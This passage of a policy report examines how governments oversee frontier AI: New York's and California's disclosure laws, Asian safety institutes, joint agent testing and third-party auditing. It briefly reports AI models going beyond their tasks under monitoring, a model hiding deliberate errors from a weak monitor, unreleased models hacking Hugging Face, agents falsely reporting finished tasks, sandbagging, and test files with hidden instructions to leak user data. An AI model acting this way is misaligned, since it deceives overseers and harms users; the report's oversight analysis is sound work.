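More is known about New York, whose new office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that its first full-time employee was deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. A compliance lawyer is a reasonable first hire for an office that has to write rules and register companies, but he will need colleagues who can interpret red-teaming results.

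DIGIT will also have other work. In Asrow (2026), *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, the acting head of the Department of Financial Services presented DIGIT as the state's central body for "digital safety and technological governance" and part of the governor's programme for online safety. A small staff with that remit could easily spend most of its time on work other than developers' reports.

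The best reason for optimism is that the department has built expertise in a new technology before. Asrow also testified that under her leadership it had tripled the staff of its virtual currency team, and that enforcement had brought in more than $200 million. The department licenses and examines virtual currency companies, but it has no comparable right to examine a frontier model.

State Attorney General Letitia James, who enforces the RAISE Act in court, is also setting up an AI enforcement unit. She announced on 17 November that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, would lead it, and hiring had begun, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

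New York's largest investment is outside both offices. On 10 November Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will test frontier systems independently and train safety experts (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). It will bring together more than 80 scientists (*New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*, 2026) and use computing power from the state's Empire AI programme (News 12, *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems*, 2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) put its funding at $55 million. That is more than three times CAISI's 2026 funding, though it may cover several years. Many of the scientists may also have other jobs.

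Shanklin (2026) wrote in *New York will independently test AI models* that the centre would check companies' work instead of taking their word for it. The centre can do that for models on the market, but the confidential summaries often concern models that nobody outside the company can use. The RAISE Act gives neither the centre nor DIGIT a right to test those models. The centre's scientists could still help DIGIT interpret the summaries. The Act lets DIGIT share them with "other governmental entities", but that term may or may not include a research centre at a state university.

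### A risk summary in California

Suppose a developer has let an unreleased model work on the company's research for three months. In its summary to Cal OES, the developer reports that an automated monitor checked 20,000 sessions and flagged 12 in which the model went beyond its task. Staff judged none of the 12 serious, so the company considers the catastrophic risk low. These figures are invented, but a real summary could plausibly be similar.

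The developer submits the summary through the portal, and Cal OES must restrict it to staff who need to see it. SB 53 requires the agency to review developers' incident reports but doesn't require anyone to review these summaries.

An official without technical training can still learn from the summary that the company is using an unreleased model, is monitoring it and has found some misbehaviour. If the previous summary reported three flagged sessions out of a similar total, the official can ask why the number has changed. The official can also compare the summary with the company's published framework. If the framework promises an outside review before heavy internal use and none took place, the company may have broken the law.

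The figure of 12 is much harder to interpret. The true number of sessions is about 13 if the monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour, but about 109 if it catches 11%. The lower rate is plausible, since OpenAI's monitor did even worse when the company told Astra to hide its deliberate errors. Checking the rate would require experiments with both the model and the monitor, and checking whether the 12 sessions were harmless would require the transcripts.

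Cal OES can ask for the transcripts, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand them. It also can't order the company to stop using the model. It could alert the attorney general, who can sue if the company sent no proper summary, made a materially misleading statement or broke its own framework. The attorney general could then seek the underlying records in the lawsuit. But an official who can't tell that 12 might mean 109 has little reason to alert the attorney general.

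CAISI would be a good choice if Cal OES wanted expert help with the summaries, but SB 53 expressly allows Cal OES to send the federal government only incident reports and whistleblowers' reports. Lawyers would have to decide whether it could also share a summary. Outside researchers can't help, because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The annual report that Cal OES must publish from January 2027 covers incidents, not summaries.

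### Can publicity replace expertise?

Supporters of disclosure laws can argue that the state needs few experts of its own, because developers publish their frameworks and test results, and researchers, journalists and rival companies read them for free. A company that lies risks a penalty. Employees can report false statements, and SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation.

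This argument is fairly strong for published documents. Anyone can compare the thresholds that companies set on the same test, and a state official would add little to what outside experts find. Requiring a company to follow its own framework is also useful because it makes a voluntary promise enforceable.

It is much weaker for the confidential summaries, which have no outside readers. Penalties don't make up for this, because both laws excuse a false statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that honestly relied on a poor monitor might not have broken any rule. The penalties are also small. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, and the maximum EU fine would be at least fifteen times as high.

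Whistleblowers are most useful when a company hides something its employees know. They are less likely to reveal a flawed test, because the people SB 53 protects often designed the test and may believe in it. The amended RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protections, although James's office has promoted a reporting portal for tech workers.

The reports could also give false assurance. A developer could truthfully tell the public that it reports its internal risks to the state every three months, and many people would assume that somebody had checked those reports. According to another California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law dropped the requirement. Such audits might not have shown that the protocols were good, but an outsider would at least have compared the reports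 with the evidence behind them.

Hiring specialists to review the summaries would cost little. If eight large developers each sent four summaries a year, a state would receive 32. Two specialists who each spent a week on every summary would need 64 person-weeks, or about one and a half full-time jobs. If New York hired three specialists at a total cost of $300,000 each and divided the cost equally among the eight developers, each would pay $112,500, or about 0.02% of the minimum revenue that qualifies a developer as large. The specialists could not verify a summary without access to the model, but they would know to ask for the monitor's catch rate.

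### Federal attempts to override the laws

The states could lose these powers. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and created a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with it. A White House official told Spangler in September 2026 that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to win in court. Congress could override the states, as the draft Great American AI Act would do for some state AI laws. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

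Both states can also accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of their own if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. New York would still receive copies of the reports, but California's law doesn't require developers to send any. Cal OES could therefore stop receiving incident reports while still receiving the internal-use summaries, which this provision does not cover.

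## Japan, South Korea and Singapore: relying on shared testing

Like most governments, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have to judge frontier models that companies build almost entirely in other countries. When a new model comes out, their officials usually get only the public system card and the commercial product. An official could use these to do the arithmetic on Astra's refusals, but could not read the transcripts behind a score or rerun a hacking test with the safeguards off.

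Japan, South Korea and Singapore each have a testing institute and belong to an international network whose members build and run tests together. The network has helped them pool their skills but has done much less to help them get access to models.

### Japan: more money than testers

Japan set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body. The Cabinet Office plan *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) says that J-AISI had 31 staff in April 2026, some of whom also worked elsewhere. According to the plan, the institute could not build its own evaluation tools or run evaluations itself, and it had not checked models for backdoors. It mainly wrote guides for companies, including one on red-teaming. For technical work it relied on national research institutes and contractors such as NEC, which built a tool that checks models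 for harmful answers.

Money is no longer J-AISI's main obstacle. Its funding in the supplementary budget rose from 380 million yen for fiscal 2024 to 8.8 billion yen for fiscal 2025. At the exchange rate in the plan, the 2025 figure is about £44 million, or two thirds of UK AISI's earlier annual budget. But supplementary budgets are not permanent funding, and some of the money pays for other work, such as research on the safety of robots that work alongside people.

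Hiring will take longer. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 staff, to match Britain. The Cabinet Office's roadmap calls for 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. The office asked ministries to lend J-AISI about 13 people for one or two years each, so they may leave just as they become useful. Only three of them would work on security, and five would work on guidelines and certification for fields such as healthcare and finance.

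Japan encourages voluntary action, according to its Cabinet Office, so J-AISI depends on what developers agree to share. It can give technical help when the government investigates AI risks under Article 16 of the 2025 AI law. Its October 2025 agreement with Anthropic covers sharing information about evaluations, developing tests and discussing trends. The plan's summary of the agreement does not mention access to unreleased models. However, a ruling-party committee wants foreign developers to ask J-AISI to test their models before release.

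### South Korea: a legal duty that may apply to no one

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body under the science ministry. Its tests cover hacking, national security risks and the behaviour of AI agents, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*.

ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026) reported that the institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, but for most of them published only the model's name and the subjects tested. The main exception was a model from the Korean company Kakao. The science ministry announced that this model had scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*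 (2025). Both comparison models dated from 2024, so the results provide little information about frontier risks. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, has since promised to publish as much as possible unless the company concerned objects.

None of the 42 evaluations took place before release. Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found in August that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving a model before release. In June, the institute signed an agreement with OpenAI to share test methods, and the ministry signed one with Anthropic that includes red-teaming of agents. These agreements could lead to early access, but they do not appear to guarantee it.

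ZDNet Korea's account gives no staff or budget figures for the institute. The science ministry plans to spend less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) on AI safety and trust in 2027, compared with more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The institute will presumably get only part of the safety and trust budget.

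South Korea has gone further than Japan in law. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and Article 32 sets safety duties for a model that meets three conditions, as summarised by the Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group, in a comment to the ministry:

- its training used at least 10^26 computing operations
- it uses state-of-the-art technology
- it could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights

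The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system for handling safety incidents. It must send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The Act also gives the institute a legal basis for its work on safety assessments, which makes it the obvious body to review these submissions. But Article 32 names the minister as the recipient, so the institute's role depends on what the ministry sends it and asks it to check.

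According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the minister can investigate whether a company has taken these steps and submitted the results. Confirming that a company has assessed its risks is much easier than telling whether it did so well. The penalties are also light. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,300, which the ministry can impose only on a company that ignores an order to comply. That is about 0.004% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year. For at least the first year, the ministry will generally not investigate or fine anyone except in cases of serious social harm, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

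When the law took effect, the government believed that no model in the world met all three conditions. This belief is hard to check because developers rarely publish how much computing they use, and the other two conditions are open to interpretation. A draft ministry notice from the summer would also let companies exclude from their totals any computing that did not materially improve the model. To dispute such a calculation, an official would have to understand the training process well.

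The draft notice would require companies to report a safety incident within 24 hours of discovering it. They would then have a week from that first report to describe their initial response, and 15 days from it to give a full account. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the ministry to postpone the notice. It argued that vague definitions would lead companies to report trivial errors, or to assess fewer risks so that they had less to report. Its members would benefit from weaker rules, but O'Brien and colleagues also warned that too many reports could overwhelm officials.

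### Singapore and the international network

Singapore's AI Safety Institute has played an outsized role in joint testing. Its published test reports describe its methods in detail, but not its staff, budget or legal powers, or any requirement that developers share results with it. Japan's Cabinet Office groups Singapore with Canada and South Korea as countries that work mainly through open-source tools and the research community, whereas Britain and the United States have built testing teams inside government.

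These institutes cooperate through a network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The network has refocused on the science behind evaluations, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

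The first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was a pilot. According to the network, members tested one model on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and UK AISI's Inspect, and compared how differences in method affected the results. The second test examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and six other members took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

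The third test covered AI agents and had two parts, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe in detail.

| | Data leaks and fraud | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Singapore | UK |
| Models tested | One large closed model and one smaller open one | Two open models |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 119 from two public benchmarks |
| Who ran the tests | Singapore, with extra experiments by France and South Korea | UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia |
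| Other members' work | Translating tasks and marking results | Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results |

The languages were English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's private data to a stranger.

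### What the testers found, and where they disagreed

The larger model passed an average of 46% of the leak and fraud tasks, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%. Some of these failures were not dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on one type of harmless task, could not get its tools to work. Such technical failures should become rarer as agents improve, even if their judgement about safety does not.

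The differences between languages also need careful reading, because with 156 tasks per language and a single run, the margin of error around a 46% pass rate is about 8 points either way. The larger model did better in English than in other languages, but the smaller one did not.

Testers often disagreed about what counted as safe, and two people could reach opposite conclusions from the same record of an agent's actions. They debated whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, and whether unblocking a website was always unsafe. Some testers forced almost every case into a pass or a fail, while others more readily decided that they could not assess a case. Seah and colleagues recommended agreeing before testing starts on how to mark ambiguous tasks.

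The exercise also compared human markers with two AI models acting as judges. The better judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI judges were usually too lenient. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the humans. Because an automatic grader can make different kinds of mistakes in different languages, a government needs people who speak each language to check the grades, and the network can supply them.

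In the hacking tests, the choice of benchmark affected the results more than any change to the testing setup. On the easier benchmark, each model had mixed results on about half of the 79 tasks, solving them on some of its ten attempts and failing on others. A tester who tried each task only once could have badly misjudged a model's ability on a particular task. Uncertainty fell little after five attempts, which is useful for an institute with little computing power.

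Doubling the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the models could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million, hardly improved their scores. It would be risky to apply this result to newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed many hours to break into UK AISI's Zero Energy network, so a tight token limit might have hidden its ability.

South Korea and Singapore have since run their own joint test of how agents leak data and published the results in June 2026. They found that an agent could complete its tasks well but still mishandle sensitive information, and that some agents reported finishing tasks when they hadn't used the necessary tools. According to ZDNet Korea, this was effectively the South Korean institute's first report with detailed figures. The report did not name the models, so companies can't tell whether the findings apply to the ones they use.

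### What sharing can replace

Methods are the easiest thing to share. The hacking tests used CAISI's version of one of the benchmarks, even though the United States did not take part in the exercise. The network also published guidance on automated evaluations in July 2026, which could help a new institute avoid mistakes that others have already made.

Findings about a model's hacking ability are useful in other countries because a company network in Seoul is much like one in London. Findings about safeguards are less useful abroad, since a filter that catches a dangerous request in English may miss it in Korean. The joint tests showed no consistent pattern that would let officials predict such misses from English results.

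Model access is much harder to share than tests. If UK AISI gave J-AISI a copy of the Zero Energy test, running it would cost little, but J-AISI would need a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards. OpenAI would have to provide that version, and the US government might have to agree.

In early June 2026 the Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics gained access to Mythos through an Anthropic programme for organisations that defend computer systems, but the American export restrictions cut them off later that month (Nam, 2026, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*). Ha Jung-woo, a senior official on South Korea's presidential AI council, warned in August that such controls could return at any time (Nam, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). South Korea is developing its own cybersecurity model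 partly because of these fears, according to Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model for cybersecurity*. That model could help protect Korean networks, but officials would not learn from it what a new American model can do.

Confidential results are also difficult to pass on. Developers may share less with UK AISI if other governments can see everything it receives. Classified findings need secure channels and cleared staff. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to use Japan's security clearance system, which would address the need for cleared staff, but Britain or the United States would still decide what to send.

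A country that depends on British or American findings is also affected by what the British and American governments decide. CAISI largely stopped publishing its research in 2026. UK AISI still publishes, but it chooses its tests for British needs and may have little reason to study how an agent handles a Korean bank's customer records. Its results can also arrive late. It published the Zero Energy findings after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so a government that relied on the public version could not have prepared before the launch.

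Japan, South Korea and Singapore would each gain little from copying UK AISI in full, because they would compete for the same few experts and still lack early access. Their small staffs would do better to check other institutes' work and test what those institutes are likely to miss, especially safeguards in local languages. If reading a developer's report and questioning the company takes 12 person-weeks, as assumed for the EU, 13 full-time specialists could cover 48 reports a year. J-AISI already has more than twice that many staff, though most do other work.

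The three countries could also ask for early access together. A developer that would turn down separate requests might accept one team with testers from several governments, particularly if the team could run Japanese and Korean tests that the company could not easily do itself. South Korea has a chance to prepare for this in its national AI safety plan, which a group of officials and outside representatives set up by the science ministry in September will draft, according to 이데일리's *‘국가 AI 안전 마스터플랜’ 속도…민관협의체 10월 본격 가동* (2026). The plan could create the channel the country lacks for receiving models before release and let the institute share that access with its partners.

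## Outside evaluators in place of government staff

A government that cannot hire enough testers can pay outside experts to evaluate results or rely on evaluations by others. The EU already does this on a small scale with its Scientific Panel, and Chinese rules let companies hire testing firms, although few seem to have done so. More ambitious proposals involve private auditors, government-funded research centres, contractors that build tests, or officials who work inside AI companies.

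To compare them, suppose that, in a hypothetical case, a developer sends a government its test results for a new model. The model scored 40% on the developer's own chemistry test, where the developer treats 50% as dangerous. It failed to break into a simulated corporate network, and attackers failed in all 300 attempts to get past its safeguards. The developer rates the model low risk, and the officials who receive the results have nobody who can check them.

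### Private auditors with deep access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use confidential company information to check frontier developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would also judge the developers' practices against relevant standards. Some of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations, such as Apollo Research, that already evaluate models, so they have a stake in the proposal.

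The paper argues that most governments struggle to recruit experts, keep them and match the pace of the industry. Using private auditors would also prevent one institution from holding all the power over AI oversight. Governments would set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. Britain's success in hiring weakens the argument about recruitment, but most governments are closer to Japan's position than to Britain's.

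The auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part of it can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor checks the main product and misses a riskier model elsewhere, such as an unreleased one like those that hacked Hugging Face.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when an attacker splits a task between two models.
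- The public product is secure, but the model's weights are easy to steal.

How much an audit can rule out depends on its "AI Assurance Level", or AAL.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, with filters on or off, the model's reasoning and some internal documents | Obvious gaps, and abilities that standard tests bring out | $300,000–600,000 |
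| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of test logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of good results | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Several million dollars a year |

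The cost estimates are very rough. The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. It counts the nonprofit evaluator METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. The paper's January 2026 forecast was that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year with enough investment. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible and might not be until 2027, even with prompt investment.

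For the invented submission, an AAL-1 auditor would run its own chemistry and hacking tests on several versions of the model. If the model did much better than the developer had reported, officials would have reason to suspect weak elicitation. But the auditor would largely have to trust the company's account of the 300 attacks. At AAL-2, it could rerun some of the company's tests and look for earlier rounds of attacks that had succeeded. It would also investigate sandbagging and confirm that the public was getting the model that had been tested.

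### What an auditor's statement would mean

Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for each level. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An official should conclude only that the auditor found no glaring problem using standard methods. Better elicitation might reveal the ability, and the company might have another model that the auditor never saw.

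An AAL-2 auditor could state that it had reproduced the company's capability tests and that the company had followed its own release procedure. This is stronger evidence, but it assumes that the auditor's samples were typical and that nobody was deceiving the auditor. An AAL-3 auditor could confirm that the company had done no secret training runs above an agreed size. An AAL-4 statement should hold even if a well-resourced company had tried to cheat, so governments might use it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

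An audit can also be out of date by the time it is finished. The paper therefore recommends that each conclusion specify the model version and settings it covers, and expire when either changes significantly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart, which is less time than some AAL-2 audits would take. Auditors would have to monitor changes between versions instead of starting again with each release.

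### Who would pay

In many industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the result, but they think this rule isn't enough, because an auditor that hopes for more work still has a reason to please its client. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. At AAL-3, the money would have to come from somewhere other than the audited company.

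One solution would be for a government to charge developers a fee and choose the auditors itself. New York plans to fund its oversight office through fees on large developers once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. If eight developers each needed a $1 million AAL-2 audit every year, the total would be $8 million, more than half of CAISI's 2026 funding. Each audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue only 0.2% of that revenue.

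### The chemistry test that Scale built for CAISI

Governments can also hire a company to build a test. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem measures how models handle chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. For example, a process for making a useful substance may also work for a dangerous one. Earlier benchmarks focused mainly on openly harmful requests.

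DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and methods of synthesis. Experts chose them, and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The typical model answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the best models are clearly ahead of the typical one. The models often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was. Even when they recognised that an answer could have harmful uses, they usually gave it. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

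A model's danger is difficult to judge from these results. Scale wanted to study how much a model helps a novice, but the accuracy score doesn't measure this directly. A model could answer 67% of the questions correctly and add little to what a novice could find in a textbook. To measure how much it adds, researchers would need to compare people working with and without the model. Answering a dual-use question also isn't necessarily a mistake, since most people who ask one may have a good reason.

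Someone who understands chemical weapons therefore has to interpret the scores. Scale's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) explains that, under the partnership, Scale builds the benchmarks and runs the tests, while the government provides subject expertise and interprets the results. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject and had to do the analysis and make the policy decisions. CAISI is well placed to interpret the results because its remit includes chemical weapons. A government without such experts could buy the same test and still not know whether a score of 67% was alarming.

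Scale has a financial interest in outside evaluation because it sells evaluations. It has also worked with leading AI developers since 2023, so some of the companies whose models it tests may be its customers. Its admission that the government must interpret the results is more credible because Scale would earn more by offering to interpret them too.

A contractor like Scale could quickly run DualChem on the new model in the invented submission. If the model scored close to the best of the other 30, its 40% on the developer's own test would look doubtful. The two tests contain different questions, so the percentages would not be directly comparable, but the model's rank would be informative. DualChem does not cover the failed hacking attempt or the 300 attacks, so the government would have to commission other tests for those. DualChem appeared 20 months after Scale and CAISI announced their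 partnership, but Fenkell thinks Scale could easily repeat the process in other subjects.

### Auditors with and without a licence

The draft Great American AI Act would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by CAISI. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the draft's two sponsors, these auditors would continuously assess whether a company's framework reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. Cybersecurity Dive described their job more narrowly, as checking whether companies complied with the draft's transparency requirements. This difference matters because a company could disclose everything about a weak chemistry test and still pass a transparency audit.

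AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*, a weak source, reports that audits would take place twice a year and that auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems. An auditor with that access could investigate every part of the invented submission. If it found the chemistry test too easy, it could recommend a harder one, but Transformer noted that the draft would not require developers to follow their auditors' recommendations.

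Anthropic favoured a looser system in a confidential bill it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that evaluators would not need a licence under the bill. The government could block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress.

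The leaked bill is also weaker than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in a June essay. The Decoder reported that he wanted compulsory testing by "qualified third parties" and a government agency able to block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks. Without licences for evaluators, the developer that hires an evaluator could be the one to decide whether it is qualified.

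Licensing lets the government reject an auditor that is incompetent or has a conflict of interest before it starts work, and remove one that performs badly. Without licences, a developer could look for a lenient evaluator, and officials might learn how good the evaluator was only from its finished report, which they may be unable to judge. Under the Anthropic bill, they might also have to rely on that report in court.

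A government that plans to rely on audits instead of its own tests has an especially strong reason to license the auditors. Some objections to licensing are reasonable while the field is so new. Nobody has agreed on what a good AI audit involves, and strict entry rules could exclude capable newcomers. CAISI, which has a few dozen staff, would also have to vet applicants, and a White House that removed CAISI's director after four days might interfere with licences too. These are reasons to make the first licences temporary and the criteria public, rather than to have no licences.

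### Research centres as assessors

The United States also has federally funded research centres, which do technical work for government departments. In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu suggests having such centres check the NSA's evaluations under Executive Order 14409. The Department of Defense would choose the centres. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Assessors and agencies would divide the work as they do under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

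These centres have fewer conflicts of interest with developers than private auditors do. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. They are less independent of the government. The NSA sets the hacking standard and is part of the Department of Defense, which would choose the centres that assess models against that standard. A centre might therefore hesitate to tell the department, its main customer, that the standard was wrong.

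A research centre could examine why the model in the invented submission failed to break into the network. Its staff might find that the developer had stopped the test too early or given the model poor tools. The current order covers only hacking, so they would not examine the chemistry results. Adding an assessor would also take time, and the government has at most 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to trusted partners. Liu accepts that her plan would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the staff and contracts.

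### Officials inside companies

Hungary has proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. According to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), a report on the Hungarian minister for science and technology, the team would take part while companies were still developing and testing their models, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of a dangerous model. Hungary published an informal discussion paper in October 2026, and Tanács promoted the idea before a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December.

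An expert inside the company could learn things that the invented submission leaves out, such as that the 300 failed attacks had followed an earlier round in which several succeeded, or that engineers had abandoned a harder chemistry test. Officials would learn this before the release, when problems are easiest to fix. The power to stop development would also go beyond any that UK AISI or CAISI has.

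But the EU would need many more experts. Placing three in each of eight companies would take 24 people, or 60% of the AI Office's safety unit of about 40. The EU would probably also need new law, since the AI Act generally does not cover testing before a model's release. Most of the companies are American, and the US government might object to foreign officials who could halt their work. Officials who spend every day with a company's engineers may also come to share their view of the risks. Martino Lena adds that extra experts would still judge models against standards that developers had set.

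Anthropic has adopted a private version of the idea, promising in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Days earlier, it had released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI early access. A government can't rely on outside evaluators at Anthropic, however good their work may be, unless it has a right to their findings. Tanács argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough and that governments had to turn them into public policy.

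### Conflicts of interest, few experts and secrecy

Outside evaluators come from the same small group of experts that governments are trying to hire. Many of these experts own shares in AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all would leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. People who had recently left an AI company could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor. These compromises are sensible, but much of an audit's quality depends on that technical work, and a specialist with shares in the company could miss a problem that the lead auditor doesn't know how to find.

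Auditors may also depend too heavily on a few clients. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Even a firm that audited all eight of the large developers assumed earlier, and earned equal fees from each, would exceed the 10% limit if it had no other clients, because each developer would provide 12.5% of its income. The paper suggests that the limit may have to be higher for frontier AI, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

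The shortage of experts is also an argument for auditors, because several governments could use the same audit. Ten specialists could spend months at one company and write one report for the EU, South Korea and Japan. Three separate teams would need more experts and take up more of the company's time. A shared audit would help only if the company agreed to share the full report, since officials cannot check an auditor's reasoning from a summary that leaves out the important details.

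Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks, especially if their auditors also work for competitors. Drawing partly on other industries, the paper suggests that auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and that different people could see different parts of the evidence. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software that lets outsiders test a model while protecting both the model and the test questions, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For now, restricting auditors' access is more practical, and financial auditors have long reviewed sensitive information under similar rules.

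### Who checks the auditors?

A government that can't tell whether a developer's results are sound may have the same trouble with an auditor's report. The auditor would have less reason to make the model look safe, but officials would still have to know whether it had used good tests and tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities.

Financial auditing offers a partial model for overseeing outside evaluators. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board sets standards, inspects auditors' work and can punish those who do badly, but it doesn't audit companies itself. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, run as a nonprofit, with standards that the government would approve.

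Such a body would need far fewer people than a government that did all the testing. Retesting the 48 models in the EU estimate would take about 44 full-time staff, at 40 person-weeks per model. If auditors did that work and inspectors repeated five of the 48 audits, the inspectors would need 200 person-weeks, or between four and five full-time staff. If each audit had a one-in-ten chance of inspection, an auditor that did ten careless audits would have a 65% chance of having at least one inspected, but a single careless audit would go uninspected 90% of the time.

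The few inspectors would have to be very good, however. Accounting inspectors can check whether an auditor followed detailed rules that the profession has developed over decades. AI has no comparable rules, so inspectors would have to judge whether the tests made sense. Brundage and colleagues point out that even financial auditing still suffers from conflicts of interest and too much attention to procedure, long after the reforms that followed Enron.

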